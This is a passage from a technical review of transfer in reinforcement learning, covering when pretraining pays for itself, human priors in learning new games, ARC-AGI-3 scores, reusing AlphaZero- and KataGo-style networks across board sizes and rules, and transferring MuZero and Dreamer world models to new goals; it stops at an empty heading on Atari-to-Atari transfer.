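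### When reuse pays for itself

Taylor and Stone distinguished between counting only the training time on the target task and counting the time on the source task as well. Most of the studies in their survey left out the source training. That is reasonable if a suitable network already exists, but a team that has to train one needs to know how many new tasks it must be used for before it saves more training time than it took.

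Let P be the cost of pretraining, C the cost of learning one new task from scratch and c the cost of learning it after transfer. For n tasks, reuse is cheaper if:

P + nc < nC, or n > P / (C − c)

Suppose pretraining takes 50 million frames, and each new task takes 10 million from scratch or 6 million after transfer, as in the example at 80 points. Transfer saves 4 million frames per task, so n must exceed 50 / 4 = 12.5 for transfer to use fewer frames overall. With 13 tasks, the total is 128 million frames with transfer and 130 million without.

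The result depends heavily on how good the from-scratch control is. If better tuning reduced C from 10 million to 7 million, the project would need more than 50 tasks to offset the pretraining. If c is as large as C, reuse never offsets it. Frames and compute need separate calculations.

### How fast people learn a new game

People often learn a game much faster than programs do, but they bring years of earlier learning. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, asked 127 people to spend at least 15 minutes playing one of four Atari games that was new to them. They told the players which keys to use but nothing about the rules.

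The players beat random play within a minute. In three of the four games, they reached the level of DeepMind's human tester, who had practised for two hours, within 15 minutes. In all four, they needed only a few minutes to pass the score that DDQN, an improved version of DQN, reached after 115 hours of play. The comparison with the tester somewhat favours the players, because their curves show each player's best score so far, while the tester's level is an average over many games.

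The researchers then tested what helped people in Frostbite, a game set on drifting ice. They blurred the birds, fish, crabs and clams for one group, showed another a video of a competent player, and gave a third the manual:

| Condition | Average score in the first game |
|---|---|
| Normal | 356 |
| Blurred animals | 417 |
| After watching a player | 1,144 |
| After reading the manual | 1,848 |

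Blurring made no significant difference. Knowing about real birds helps little in a game where birds push the player around. But the players could still recognise the ice, water and igloo, so they had many familiar cues.

### Removing the familiar cues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues removed many more cues. In their game, the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They redrew the game in several ways without changing its layout, rules or shortest solution, and 120 new players tried each version.

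| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space drawn like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All these visual cues hidden | About 20 | About 40 |

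Nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 people did in the version with plain blocks. Hiding which things were objects slowed people more than hiding what the objects were, so general assumptions seem to have helped more than knowledge of keys and spikes. This fits the Frostbite result, where players could still see that the blurred animals were objects.

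Dubey and colleagues also checked whether the new drawings made the screen harder to interpret. They trained a reinforcement learning program on versions of a smaller game, because the full game was too hard for it. Three of the changes made no significant difference to the program, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attributed this to its convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole screen and so has a built-in tendency to treat similar-looking things alike. A convolutional network therefore starts with some useful assumptions even when its weights are random.

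Familiar cues can also lower people's scores. In another small game, people went straight to a princess, which ended the game before they found rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Tsividis, Loula and colleagues drew every object as a plain coloured block in 90 simple games. Their 300 human players still usually finished within 1,000 actions. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 of the games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. Efficiency here combines the share of levels completed with the number completed per action.

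The researchers also built a program, EMPA, with some of the assumptions people seem to make. It assumes that a game consists of objects that push, destroy or collect one another on contact, and it seeks out contacts it hasn't yet seen. Its efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games. When the researchers replaced its exploration with mostly random exploration, it failed about as often as DDQN. But EMPA had a large advantage because it received a list of objects and their positions instead of a screen image and described rules in a subset of the language used to write the games.

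### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games designed to be unfamiliar to both people and machines. Players get no instructions and have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that an earlier baseline, the second-best human result, depended too much on lucky early choices.

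ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which doesn't mean an average person scores 100%. According to an ARC Prize passage reposted by the forum user brianpeiris, ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them solved every level. Another forum user, momom2, estimated from published graphs that the average person would score between 40% and 80%.

The best machines now score close to 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November 2026 scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These are large language models, not planners like MuZero. In September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

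Test conditions had a large effect on these scores. With the same weights, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) noted that GPT-6.2 also used such software when it scored 100%.

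A system can also learn these games without changing its weights. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open-weight language model on one GPU. The model tested guesses about each game's rules and saved the results in files it could read later.

ARC-AGI-3 lacks the main control for a test of transfer, since nobody has run the same systems without their earlier training. Its action counts also leave out that training, and outsiders don't have a full list of what the models trained on. The scores show that a system with extensive earlier training can learn unfamiliar games in as few actions as people do. Such training isn't enough by itself, because several smaller language models still scored below 6%.

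### How much of the gap comes from earlier learning

Dubey and colleagues' figures suggest that, roughly, people needed 3,000 actions in the small game and the program needed 4 million, a ratio of 1,300 to 1. When new drawings removed the familiar objects and surfaces, people needed 6,500 actions, which reduced the ratio to about 600 to 1. In the larger game, hiding all the visual cues made people about 11 times slower. If the same slowdown applied to the small game, people would need about 33,000 actions, and the ratio would still be about 120 to 1.

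Visual knowledge would then account for a factor of 11, which is probably too low. Many players gave up on the hardest version, and those who continued still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. Turning gravity sideways in the original game raised the average time from 1.8 to about 3 minutes, and so did reversing the keys.

The remaining factor of 120 is due partly to other things people know and partly to the weakness of the program. Dubey and colleagues counted only runs that succeeded, so 4 million actions understates how many the program needed. Better algorithms can close much of this kind of gap without any earlier training, as EfficientZero did in Atari.

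None of these studies separates what people learned from what they were born with, and Tsividis and colleagues left that question open in 2021. Dubey and colleagues noted that the assumptions most useful to players of their game appear early in life. Infants have a basic notion of objects by two months and start grouping things by similarity at three to five months, but they don't recognise individual objects quickly until about 18 to 24 months. Pretraining a planner on a few other games may teach it none of these general assumptions, so how quickly people learn a new game is weak evidence of how much such pretraining will help.

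## Reusing a network on another board size or rule set

A network is easiest to reuse when only the board size or a single rule changes, because most of the game stays the same. Go has the same pieces, rules and aim on a 13 × 13 board as on a 19 × 19 board, whereas chess and Go need different inputs and outputs. Reuse can still fail if the network's layers work with only one board size, or if its policy and values suit only the old version of the game.

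### Networks that accept any board size

Many networks in AlphaZero's style end in *fully connected* layers, which have a separate weight for each pair of input and output numbers. Connecting one 19 × 19 plane to Go's 362 move outputs takes 361 × 362 = 130,682 weights, each linking one point to one move. A 13 × 13 board needs 169 × 170 = 28,730 weights, and there is no rule for choosing them from the old ones.

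A *convolutional* layer calculates a new number for each point on the board from that point and its neighbours. It uses the same weights everywhere, so a 3 × 3 filter has nine weights per input plane on a board of any size. In a *fully convolutional* network, a convolution also produces the move outputs for each point. The value of the position has to be a single number, so the network first averages each plane over the whole board. This *global pooling* gives one number per plane, whatever the board size.

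Designing a network to work on different board sizes doesn't seem to reduce its playing strength. In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021), Soemers, Mella and colleagues compared several designs after training each for 24 hours. Fully convolutional networks generally played better than those with fully connected layers, and adding pooling usually improved play further.

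A *graph network* treats the squares as nodes and the possible moves as edges between them. It applies one set of weights to every node and another to every edge, and calculates a move's probability from that move's edge. *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (Rigaux and Kashima, 2024) used 1,858 edges for the normal chess board and 455 for a 5 × 5 board. AlphaZero has 4,672 outputs for chess, including many for moves that would leave the board.

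A *transformer* turns each point on the board into a list of numbers, called a token, and combines information from all the tokens. AlphaViT (Fujita, 2024) adds one token for the value, one that identifies the game, and one for passing. The same few layers then convert every point's token into a move probability. AlphaViT also learns a set of numbers that mark positions on the board, which it stretches or shrinks to fit a new board size.

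### Matching the planes of two games

Soemers and colleagues studied transfer in Ludii, software that describes hundreds of board games in a common language. Two games can differ in their input planes and kinds of move as well as in board size, so the researchers needed a way to decide where each weight from the old network belongs in the new one.

Most input planes match directly, such as the one that shows whose turn it is. For pieces, the method first looks for the same name in both games. If it finds none, it compares the written rules of the pieces and counts the edits needed to turn one description into the other. When source plane i matches target plane j, the method copies the weights that lead from it to each plane k of the first hidden layer:

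W_target(k, j) = W_source(k, i)

A target plane without a match starts with random weights, or with zeros in a zero-shot test. Source planes that match nothing drop out.

The outputs need similar treatment. In games where players only place pieces, such as Go and Hex, Ludii uses one output plane for all placements. In games where pieces move, such as chess, it uses 49, one for each combination of seven horizontal and seven vertical distances. A network transferred from a placement game to a movement game gets 49 copies of its one plane, so at first it can't distinguish moves that differ only in direction and distance. When a network is transferred from a movement game to a placement game, almost nothing in the policy's last layer carries over.

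Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2024) say in *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* that they wrote these matching rules once for all of Ludii, which had grown to over 1,000 games, rather than separately for each pair.

### Win rates before and after fine-tuning

In 2021, Soemers and colleagues ran experiments on 39 variants of nine games: Breakthrough, Broken Line, Diagonal Hex, Gomoku, Hex, HeXentafl, Konane, Pentalath and Yavalath. They trained one network per variant for 20 hours on eight GPUs. They then tested each network on every other variant of its game by playing 300 games against the network trained on that variant. After fine-tuning each transferred network on the new variant for 20 hours, they tested it again. They also tried 96 transfers between different games.

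The medians and counts below are calculated from the published win rates. A score of 50% means the transferred network and its opponent were equally strong.

| Change from source to target | Transfers | Zero-shot median | Zero-shot above 50% | Fine-tuned median | Fine-tuned above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller to larger board | 54 | 44% | 25 | 74% | 51 |
| Larger to smaller board | 54 | 11% | 0 | 51% | 29 |
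| Board shape | 20 | 0% | 0 | 56% | 16 |
| Winning condition (16 of the 22 also change the board) | 22 | 0% | 0 | 50% | 6 |
| Different game | 96 | 0% | 2 | 53% | 60 |

Transfer to larger boards worked best. With no further training, the network from 9 × 9 Hex won every game against the networks trained on 13 × 13 and 19 × 19 boards. But those opponents were weak, because games on a large board last longer and each evaluation takes more time, so they got much less training in 20 hours. The network trained on 19 × 19 Hex won no games on the smaller boards. These results support starting on a small board when training time is limited, but they don't show that a small-board network can beat a fully trained large-board one.

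Transferring a network to a smaller board helped little and sometimes did lasting harm. In Diagonal Hex, where only diagonal connections count, the network trained on the 19 × 19 board lost every game on the 11 × 11 board, even after fine-tuning. In Konane, a Hawaiian game of jumping captures, the network transferred from 12 × 12 to 8 × 8 scored 21%.

In Breakthrough, a race to the far side of the board, networks transferred between square and hexagonal boards won at most 3% of games before any training on the new board. After fine-tuning, a network first trained on the smallest hexagonal board scored 95% on the 8 × 8 square board.

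In misère Hex, the player who connects the two sides loses. Every network trained on ordinary Hex lost all its misère games zero-shot, but after fine-tuning, the one from the 11 × 11 board won 98% against a network trained only on misère Hex. It probably already recognised connections and only had to learn that making one loses the game. A zero-shot score of 0% therefore doesn't rule out useful transfer. In Broken Line, where players need a diagonal line of three to six pieces, all 12 fine-tuned networks scored between 47% and 51%, so earlier training made no visible difference.

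The best zero-shot result between different games was 97%, for a network trained on Minishogi, which has a 5 × 5 board, and tested on full shogi. A network trained on Hasami Shogi scored 53% at full shogi, although Hasami Shogi has only one type of piece and captured pieces cannot return to the board. The shogi opponent must have been very weak after its 20 hours of training.

The worst negative transfer was from Diagonal Hex to ordinary Hex, where 18 of the 30 networks still scored below 50% after fine-tuning and two lost every game. Soemers and colleagues suggested that the connection rules may be too different. They also pointed out that some versions of Diagonal Hex often end in ties, which are impossible in Hex, so the transferred value function predicts the wrong results.

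These comparisons are biased towards transfer in two ways. Each fine-tuned network trained for 40 hours in total and its opponent for 20, so the results show that transfer saves training time only when the source network already exists. Some transferred networks were also larger than their opponents. The network transferred from Squava to Connect6, both line-forming games, scored 94% with 23% more weights than its opponent. When the hidden layers were equally wide, it scored 41%.

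Chance may explain part of that drop, because each result comes from a single training run. In another test, the researchers gave the last layers new random weights before fine-tuning. This made little difference overall, but the score for transfer from misère Hex to 19 × 19 Hex rose from 22% to 84%.

### Starting small with graph networks and transformers

Rigaux and Kashima trained a graph network called AlphaGateau on 5 × 5 chess for 100 rounds of self-play and training. It had a rating of 807 on the normal board, which it had not been trained on. A couple of rounds of fine-tuning raised this to 1,181, and 100 rounds raised it to 1,876. In one game before fine-tuning, it seemed to undervalue a knight, probably because knights have little room on a 5 × 5 board.

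An AlphaGateau with half as many layers reached about the same rating as the 1,876 above after 100 rounds of training from scratch on the normal board. By the published times, the smaller network needed about 525 GPU-hours, while the larger one needed 330 for the 5 × 5 training and 810 for fine-tuning. Rigaux and Kashima did not report training the larger network from scratch, so their results don't show whether starting on the small board saved any GPU time.

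The graph design made a much clearer difference. After 500 rounds from scratch, the smaller AlphaGateau reached 2,105, while a convolutional network with twice as many weights reached 667. The researchers had not tuned the convolutional network carefully, and they trained each network only once. They also describe an earlier graph network for Othello and Gomoku, by Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv, that could train on boards of different sizes and learned about ten times faster than an AlphaZero baseline.

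Fujita trained one AlphaViT network on Connect Four, Gomoku and Othello together and compared it with a separate AlphaZero for each game and board size. This AlphaViT trained only on the large boards, so its games on the small boards test zero-shot transfer.

| Game (large board, small board) | AlphaZero, large | AlphaViT, large | AlphaZero, small | AlphaViT, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four (7 × 6, 5 × 4) | 2,114 | 1,950 | 1,769 | 1,402 |
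| Gomoku (9 × 9, 6 × 6) | 2,038 | 2,024 | 1,807 | 1,656 |
| Othello (8 × 8, 6 × 6) | 1,996 | 1,910 | 2,034 | 1,090 |

The shared network was rated within 164 points of AlphaZero on the boards it had trained on. On the small Othello board, it played worse than a plain tree search with 100 simulations and no network, which was rated 1,367. An AlphaViT trained only on large-board Othello reached a rating of 1,819 on the small board.

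Networks that moved from small boards to large ones without further training were 486 to 912 points below AlphaZero, far worse than Soemers and colleagues found in Hex. The opponents may explain much of the difference, since Fujita's AlphaZero had trained properly on the large boards.

Fine-tuning gave better results. Fujita trained larger versions of the network for 200 rounds on a small board and then on the large one, and compared them with the same networks started from random weights. Training on the small board first raised ratings in Gomoku and Othello, especially early in training, but gave little or no improvement in Connect Four.

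### Training on several sizes and rules from the beginning

KataGo avoids much of the transfer problem by training a single network on many versions of Go at once. Wu chose the size of each game at random from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19. Most games used the larger boards, because smaller ones need less data. By Wu's weighting, 19 × 19 games made up 37.5% of the total at one stage, then 50%, and later 67%.

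KataGo's training batches mix positions of all board sizes, so it places smaller boards inside a 19 × 19 grid and fills the rest with zeros. Convolutions would put other values in the empty area, and these would affect the board in the next layer. To prevent this, KataGo resets everything outside the board to zero after each convolution. It also divides its averages by the number of points on the actual board.

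Wu's experiments suggest that the mixture slightly sped up learning at the start, presumably because patterns from small boards also apply to large ones. Later in training, it made play on the 19 × 19 board somewhat weaker.

KataGo also trains under several sets of Go rules and many values of komi, the points given to the second player as compensation. The network takes these settings as inputs, so it can value the same position differently under different rules. A chess network trained this way on both ordinary and Armageddon scoring could learn separate values for each. But the method covers only the rules used in training.

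KataGo's networks also work to some extent on boards larger than any in their training. A post in the forum thread *Large board go (21x21 and up)* reported that networks trained on boards up to 19 × 19 seemed to play reasonably at 29 × 29 but produced absurd evaluations at around 40 × 40 and above. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, the official networks already start to behave nonsensically once the sides are in the 30s. A network that one user fine-tuned for months to play on such boards almost always beats the official ones there.

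A likely reason for the limit is that each 3 × 3 convolution carries information only one point further, so a network with few layers can't combine information from distant parts of a big board except through pooling. Similarly, according to KataGo, a small network with six blocks of layers may misjudge very large groups of stones even at 19 × 19.

Fine-tuning a network on one board size can also destroy its ability to play on others, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. A KataGo network trained for a few months on only 9 × 9 positions became one of the strongest at that size, but its developers warn that it will have lost the ability to evaluate other sizes.

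Joint training on many sizes also works outside board games, although it can be hard to tell what it contributes. *Finding Increasingly Large Extremal Graphs with AlphaZero and Tabu Search* (Mehrabian, Anand and colleagues, 2023) applies AlphaZero to the mathematical problem of finding the most lines that can connect n points without forming a triangle or a four-sided loop. Each move adds or removes one line, and the reward is the change in the number of lines minus the number of forbidden loops. One network handles many values of n, with zeros for unused points and an extra input plane to mark the real ones.

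AlphaZero did well only on graphs of up to about 30 points when it started from an empty graph. It did much better when it started from a good graph that was one to four points smaller. But those smaller graphs came from tabu search, a method without learning that makes the best available change at each step and avoids undoing recent ones. When tabu search also started from smaller graphs, it matched AlphaZero on 41 of the 47 sizes from 54 to 100 and found graphs with one more line on the other six. Mehrabian and colleagues concluded that the main improvement came from reusing smaller solutions. They didn't compare the shared network with separate networks for each size, so the benefit of sharing weights is unknown.

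### Choosing between reuse and retraining

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero separately for each of nine chess variants, including one without castling. Separate training suits a study of how a rule changes the game, because a network carried over from ordinary chess might still favor moves that suited the old rules. It also takes a lot of computation. If each variant took the 45,000 TPU-hours of self-play available to AlphaZero's original chess run, all nine would take 405,000.

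The evidence suggests, as a rough rule, that fine-tuning the old network is the better first choice if the rules stay the same and the board gets larger. If the board gets smaller, training from scratch takes little compute and usually produces an equally strong network. If the winning condition, the board's shape or the pieces change, the outcome is too uncertain to predict, so a team should run a short trial before choosing between the two. A team that knows all the sizes and rules in advance can train one network on them together, as KataGo does, and accept a small loss of strength on the most important size.

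The trial is a match between the fine-tuned network and the usual from-scratch control. If they are equally strong and play 300 games, the standard error of the score is at most:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 300) = 0.029

Scores from about 44% to 56% are consistent with no difference. A score below that range clearly suggests negative transfer, especially if a second pair of runs gives a similar result.

Some problems show up before the match. The value function may keep predicting results that the new game rarely or never produces, such as ties in Hex. Comparing its predictions with the first few hundred self-play results would reveal this. For larger Go boards, KataGo's release notes list noisier evaluations, less accurate score estimates and misjudged large groups as possible problems. If the network must still play the old version, regular test games on the old board will show whether fine-tuning is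 weakening its play there.

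## Moving a learned model to a new goal or a new game

Most of what a trained network has learned still applies when only the board size changes. But a new goal can require actions that were never rewarded before, and a new game can change how everything on the screen behaves. Either change can affect MuZero's learned model as well as its policy and value function, because the old rewards helped shape all three.

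### New layouts and new goals

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested MuZero separately on new layouts and new goals. The tests on new layouts used Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games that generate their levels at random. Each program trained on 500 levels of a game for 30 million frames, then played unseen levels with no further training. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the lowest possible in a game and 1 the highest.

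The control was a Q-learning program, which estimates the value of each action and acts without search. It shared MuZero's code, network design and way of reusing stored data, so the researchers could add the other components one at a time:

| Program | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning, also trained to predict five steps ahead | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also trained to redraw the screen | 0.57 |
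| MuZero with a contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with a self-predictive loss | 0.64 |

Learning a model raised the score by 0.09 even though the Q-learning program never searched with it, and MuZero's planning added another 0.05. The last three rows show results with added training signals that don't depend on the reward. The self-predictive loss works much like EfficientZero's consistency loss. The contrastive loss trains the model to distinguish the real later screen from unrelated ones. With this loss, MuZero needed 10 million frames to match the score that ordinary MuZero reached after 30 million.

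These losses barely helped when the program had trained on only 10 levels, but they helped a great deal with 100 or more. A decoder test in the game Chaser suggests why. When ordinary MuZero predicted five steps ahead, its hidden state lost the exact position of the player's character, while a version trained to redraw the screen kept it. The position affected the reward, so a value-equivalent model couldn't safely ignore it, but rewards alone were a poor way to learn it.

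For new goals the researchers used Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm opens doors, pushes objects and so on. Its ML-10 test has ten training tasks and ML-45 has 45, each with a separate set of new tasks. The programs trained for 50 million steps and then had 10 million more for fine-tuning on the new tasks. The table gives success rates:

| Program | ML-10: training tasks | ML-10: new tasks, zero-shot | ML-10: new tasks, fine-tuned | ML-45: training tasks | ML-45: new tasks, zero-shot | ML-45: new tasks, fine-tuned |
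|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |
| MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| MuZero, also trained to redraw the screen | 97.8% | 25.0% | 97.5% | 74.9% | 18.5% | 81.7% |

MuZero's success rate fell by about three quarters when the task changed. MAML and RL², two programs designed to adapt within a few attempts, reached success rates of 32% to 40% on the new tasks, but they had trained for about 400 million steps and received the positions of objects instead of camera images.

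A network that starts from random weights also learns a lot in 10 million steps, so the much better fine-tuned figures are not in themselves evidence of transfer. The pretrained networks had lower regret than networks trained from scratch, a difference that Anand and colleagues described as weak positive transfer. On ML-45, MuZero's fine-tuned success rate was no higher than Q-learning's.

Transfer worked better when the goal changed less. In ML-1, where the task stays the same and only the target's position is new, both MuZero and Q-learning were almost perfect without further training.

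Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* that the new tasks in ML-10 include objects the program has never seen. The fall from 97.6% to 26.5% therefore reflects both the new goal and the unfamiliar objects.

### Four possible causes of weak transfer

Anand and colleagues offered four explanations for the weak results on new tasks. Their experiments don't settle which is right, but each explanation suggests a change that should help if it is correct:

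| Possible cause | A change that would test it |
|---|---|
| The training data covers mainly what the old tasks rewarded | Collect the data by exploring without a goal |
| The hidden state keeps mainly the features that mattered for the old rewards | Add losses that do not depend on rewards |
| The program must discover the new reward before it can plan for it | Supply the new reward function |
| A history of 15 frames is too short to work out what the task is | Lengthen the history |

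Training MuZero to reconstruct the screen tested whether lost features were to blame for the poor transfer. It changed the zero-shot success rate by less than two percentage points on either set of tasks. This is evidence against lost features as the main cause, but it isn't decisive. The network still trained on data from the old tasks, and learning to reconstruct familiar scenes doesn't teach it what happens when the arm pushes an object that those tasks didn't require it to touch.

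A cleaner experiment would test the two changes separately and together. It would train four models, on either old-task data or exploration data, with or without the extra loss, and then change only the reward. If exploration data helped only when combined with the extra loss, both biased data and lost features would be hurting transfer. Repeating all four tests with the new reward function supplied would show how much of the remaining gap comes from having to discover it.

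### Exploring before the goal is known

Walker and colleagues changed the data. Their version of MuZero first explored with no task reward, using a method called random network distillation to generate a reward for novelty. A fixed network with random weights turns each screen into a set of numbers, z, and a second network learns to predict them. The novelty reward is the squared error of that prediction:

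e = (z − ẑ)²

The error is small for familiar screens and large for new ones, so the program explores screens it hasn't encountered. The researchers then switched the program to the real task reward and fine-tuned it.

One of the test environments was Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft. It has 22 achievements, such as gathering wood or making a tool. Exploration lasted 150 million steps and fine-tuning lasted 1 million. The score depends on how often the player unlocks each achievement during training, and gives extra weight to the hard ones.

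| Explored with | Fine-tuned with | Crafter score | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | MuZero | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| MuZero | Q-learning | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Q-learning | MuZero | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| No exploration | MuZero | 4.4 | 8.5 |

In Crafter, 150 million steps of exploration nearly quadrupled MuZero's score, to 16.4, but the control, MuZero without exploration, was weak. DreamerV3 scored 14.5 with no exploration phase, and the gap between the two scores is about as large as the variation between runs. A better algorithm therefore gave most of the same improvement in Crafter.

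RoboDesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk, comes closer to changing only the reward, because exploration and fine-tuning use the same objects. Across nine tasks, the model pretrained through exploration learned faster than MuZero trained from scratch, especially on tasks with several stages such as lifting a ball, but its final performance was no better. On ML-10, where the objects were unfamiliar, its lead was small and disappeared after about 20 million of the 85 million frames. Networks pretrained through exploration with Q-learning did worse on ML-10 than MuZero trained from scratch.

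Biased data therefore can't fully explain the weak results on Meta-World. Exploration helped when the environment stayed the same but did little when new objects appeared later, probably because the model could transfer only what it had learned about the arm's movement. The three environments differ in many other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

Walker and colleagues also transferred parts of the network separately in Crafter. Transferring the dynamics function helped, and so did transferring the policy, even though it had been trained only to seek novelty. A policy that can already move around and gather things gives MuZero's search a better start than a random one. Transferring the value and reward outputs made no visible difference.

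Keller, Kutscher and colleagues published a much broader comparison, *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, in November 2026. They tried 24 ways of rewarding exploration with each of three Dreamer-type models. In Craftax, a faster version of Crafter, the best combination used Never Give Up, which rewards novelty both within the current game and over the program's whole history. After 5 million steps of exploration and 500,000 steps on the task, it scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for a program trained from scratch for 500,000 steps.

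Training from scratch took about 3.11 million steps to reach 15.8, so exploration cut the experience needed on the task by a factor of six. Including the exploration, the total was 5.5 million steps, well above 3.11 million. By the break-even formula for reuse, the number of tasks must exceed:

5 / (3.11 − 0.5) = 1.9

Two tasks in the same world would thus save at least as much data as the exploration used, if the second saved as much as the first. This estimate is optimistic because 15.8 is the best result from 72 combinations. In Craftax, many of the methods that rewarded visiting rare states or learning distinct skills did no better than random exploration.

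### Supplying the new reward

A program that receives the new reward function doesn't have to discover it. MuZero has no obvious place to put one, since its reward output reads an array of numbers whose meaning nobody chose. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, changed DreamerV3 so that its reward prediction depends only on a few named facts about the state, such as the player's coordinates. The model predicts a probability for each possible set of facts, s, and averages the reward function over them:

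p(r | hidden state) = Σ_s p(r | s) × p(s | hidden state)

Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the square at column 8, row 3. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 that the player is in column 8 and 0.8 that it is in row 3, the predicted reward is the product, 0.72. To move the goal to column 2, row 9, the user replaces p(r | s) so that it uses the probabilities for the new square. The rest of the hidden state still holds the other information needed for control, such as the direction the player is facing.

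The researchers trained each model with one goal and then gave it another on the far side of the map. In Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, the new goal was a different arrangement of the boxes. The programs planned with a tree search of 256 simulations per move and no further training. These are the success rates for models that had the correct facts for every state during training:

| Environment | Easy (near the goal) | Medium | Hard (far from the goal) |
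|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Large grid | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Small 3D rooms | 78% | 100% | 67% |
| Large 3D rooms | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Sokoban | 100% | 100% | 67% |

The overall success rate was 75.6%. It fell to 69.6% when the model had received the correct facts for only a few places, such as the centre of each room. The same search with a perfect simulator succeeded 79.3% of the time, so errors in the learned model account for little of the failure. The search had no value function for the new goal, and when the goal was too many moves away, few or no simulations found a reward. Hamrick and colleagues had seen MuZero's search fail for a similar reason.

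Training a new policy and value function inside the frozen model largely overcame this. Models with full labels adapted to all five new tasks almost immediately, without any new steps in the real environment. Ordinary DreamerV3, given its old experience relabelled with the new rewards, failed on every task except the small grid.

A learned model can therefore transfer well when the world stays the same and the reward is supplied. But someone has to choose the facts before training and usually has to label them, and every later reward must depend only on those facts. In the room with the door and the lamp, a model whose only named fact was the state of the door could not use a reward for switching on the lamp. The tests also used small worlds and DreamerV3, so they don't show that the same change would work in MuZero on Atari.

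### Choosing what the hidden state keeps

A model may transfer badly because its hidden state holds too little, as with the lamp, or because irrelevant details affect its predictions. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, tried to keep only what each task needs. They added a mask, m, to DreamerV3's hidden state, s. Each entry of the mask lies between 0 and 1, and the policy sees only the product m ⊙ s, in which the mask has scaled each number up or down. Training favours masks that still allow accurate reward predictions:

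log p(r | m ⊙ s, a)

It also penalises the size of the mask, so that numbers which don't help drop out.

A mask hides information from one task but leaves the full hidden state intact, so it need not conflict with the lesson of the lamp example. Each new task gets its own mask over the old state, and the network can add new numbers to the state for things that earlier tasks didn't involve.

The researchers trained their program on four Meta-World tasks, including unlocking a door and opening a drawer, and tested it on new combinations, such as opening the door and closing the drawer. They also tested it on pushing a coffee cup, where both the object and the action were new. The program learned the new tasks with less experience than the other programs and often scored about 90% as high as a program that received the true state of the world. The mask made a larger difference on new tasks than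 any other part of the training objective.

These tests still involved some learning on each new task, so they measure faster adaptation and not zero-shot transfer. In a block-stacking task, the hidden state recorded the positions and orientations of the blocks and the gripper, but not the size of the blocks or whether the gripper was open, so a later task that depended on either would need new data.

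The form of the input can matter as much as what the model keeps. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained two planning programs, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC (the predecessor of TD-MPC2), in one room of a grid world and measured how well their models predicted single moves in other rooms. The rules never changed. A step forward always moved the player one square unless something was in the way. The researchers compared the error in a new room, E, with the average error in the training room:

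G = log₁₀(E / E_train)

A value of 1 means ten times the error. When the programs received the player's coordinates, the error rose substantially in the new rooms. It also rose in exact copies of the training room shifted 26 or 39 squares along the map. When the programs received the distances to the nearest obstacles, the error was much more stable. When they received both kinds of input, its stability was in between.

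This happens because a model trained on columns 1 to 13 has never seen column 40, even though walking works the same way there. The distance measurements stay the same when the room moves, but a designer can't always find an input like that. A convolutional network like MuZero's may suffer less when the room moves. Mesbah and Wu measured only prediction errors, not how well the programs played.

A team that plans to reuse a model can repeat this test with little effort by moving or redrawing a familiar situation without changing its rules, then checking whether the predictions stay accurate. A model that fails is unlikely to predict accurately after a harder change.

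### From one Atari game to another

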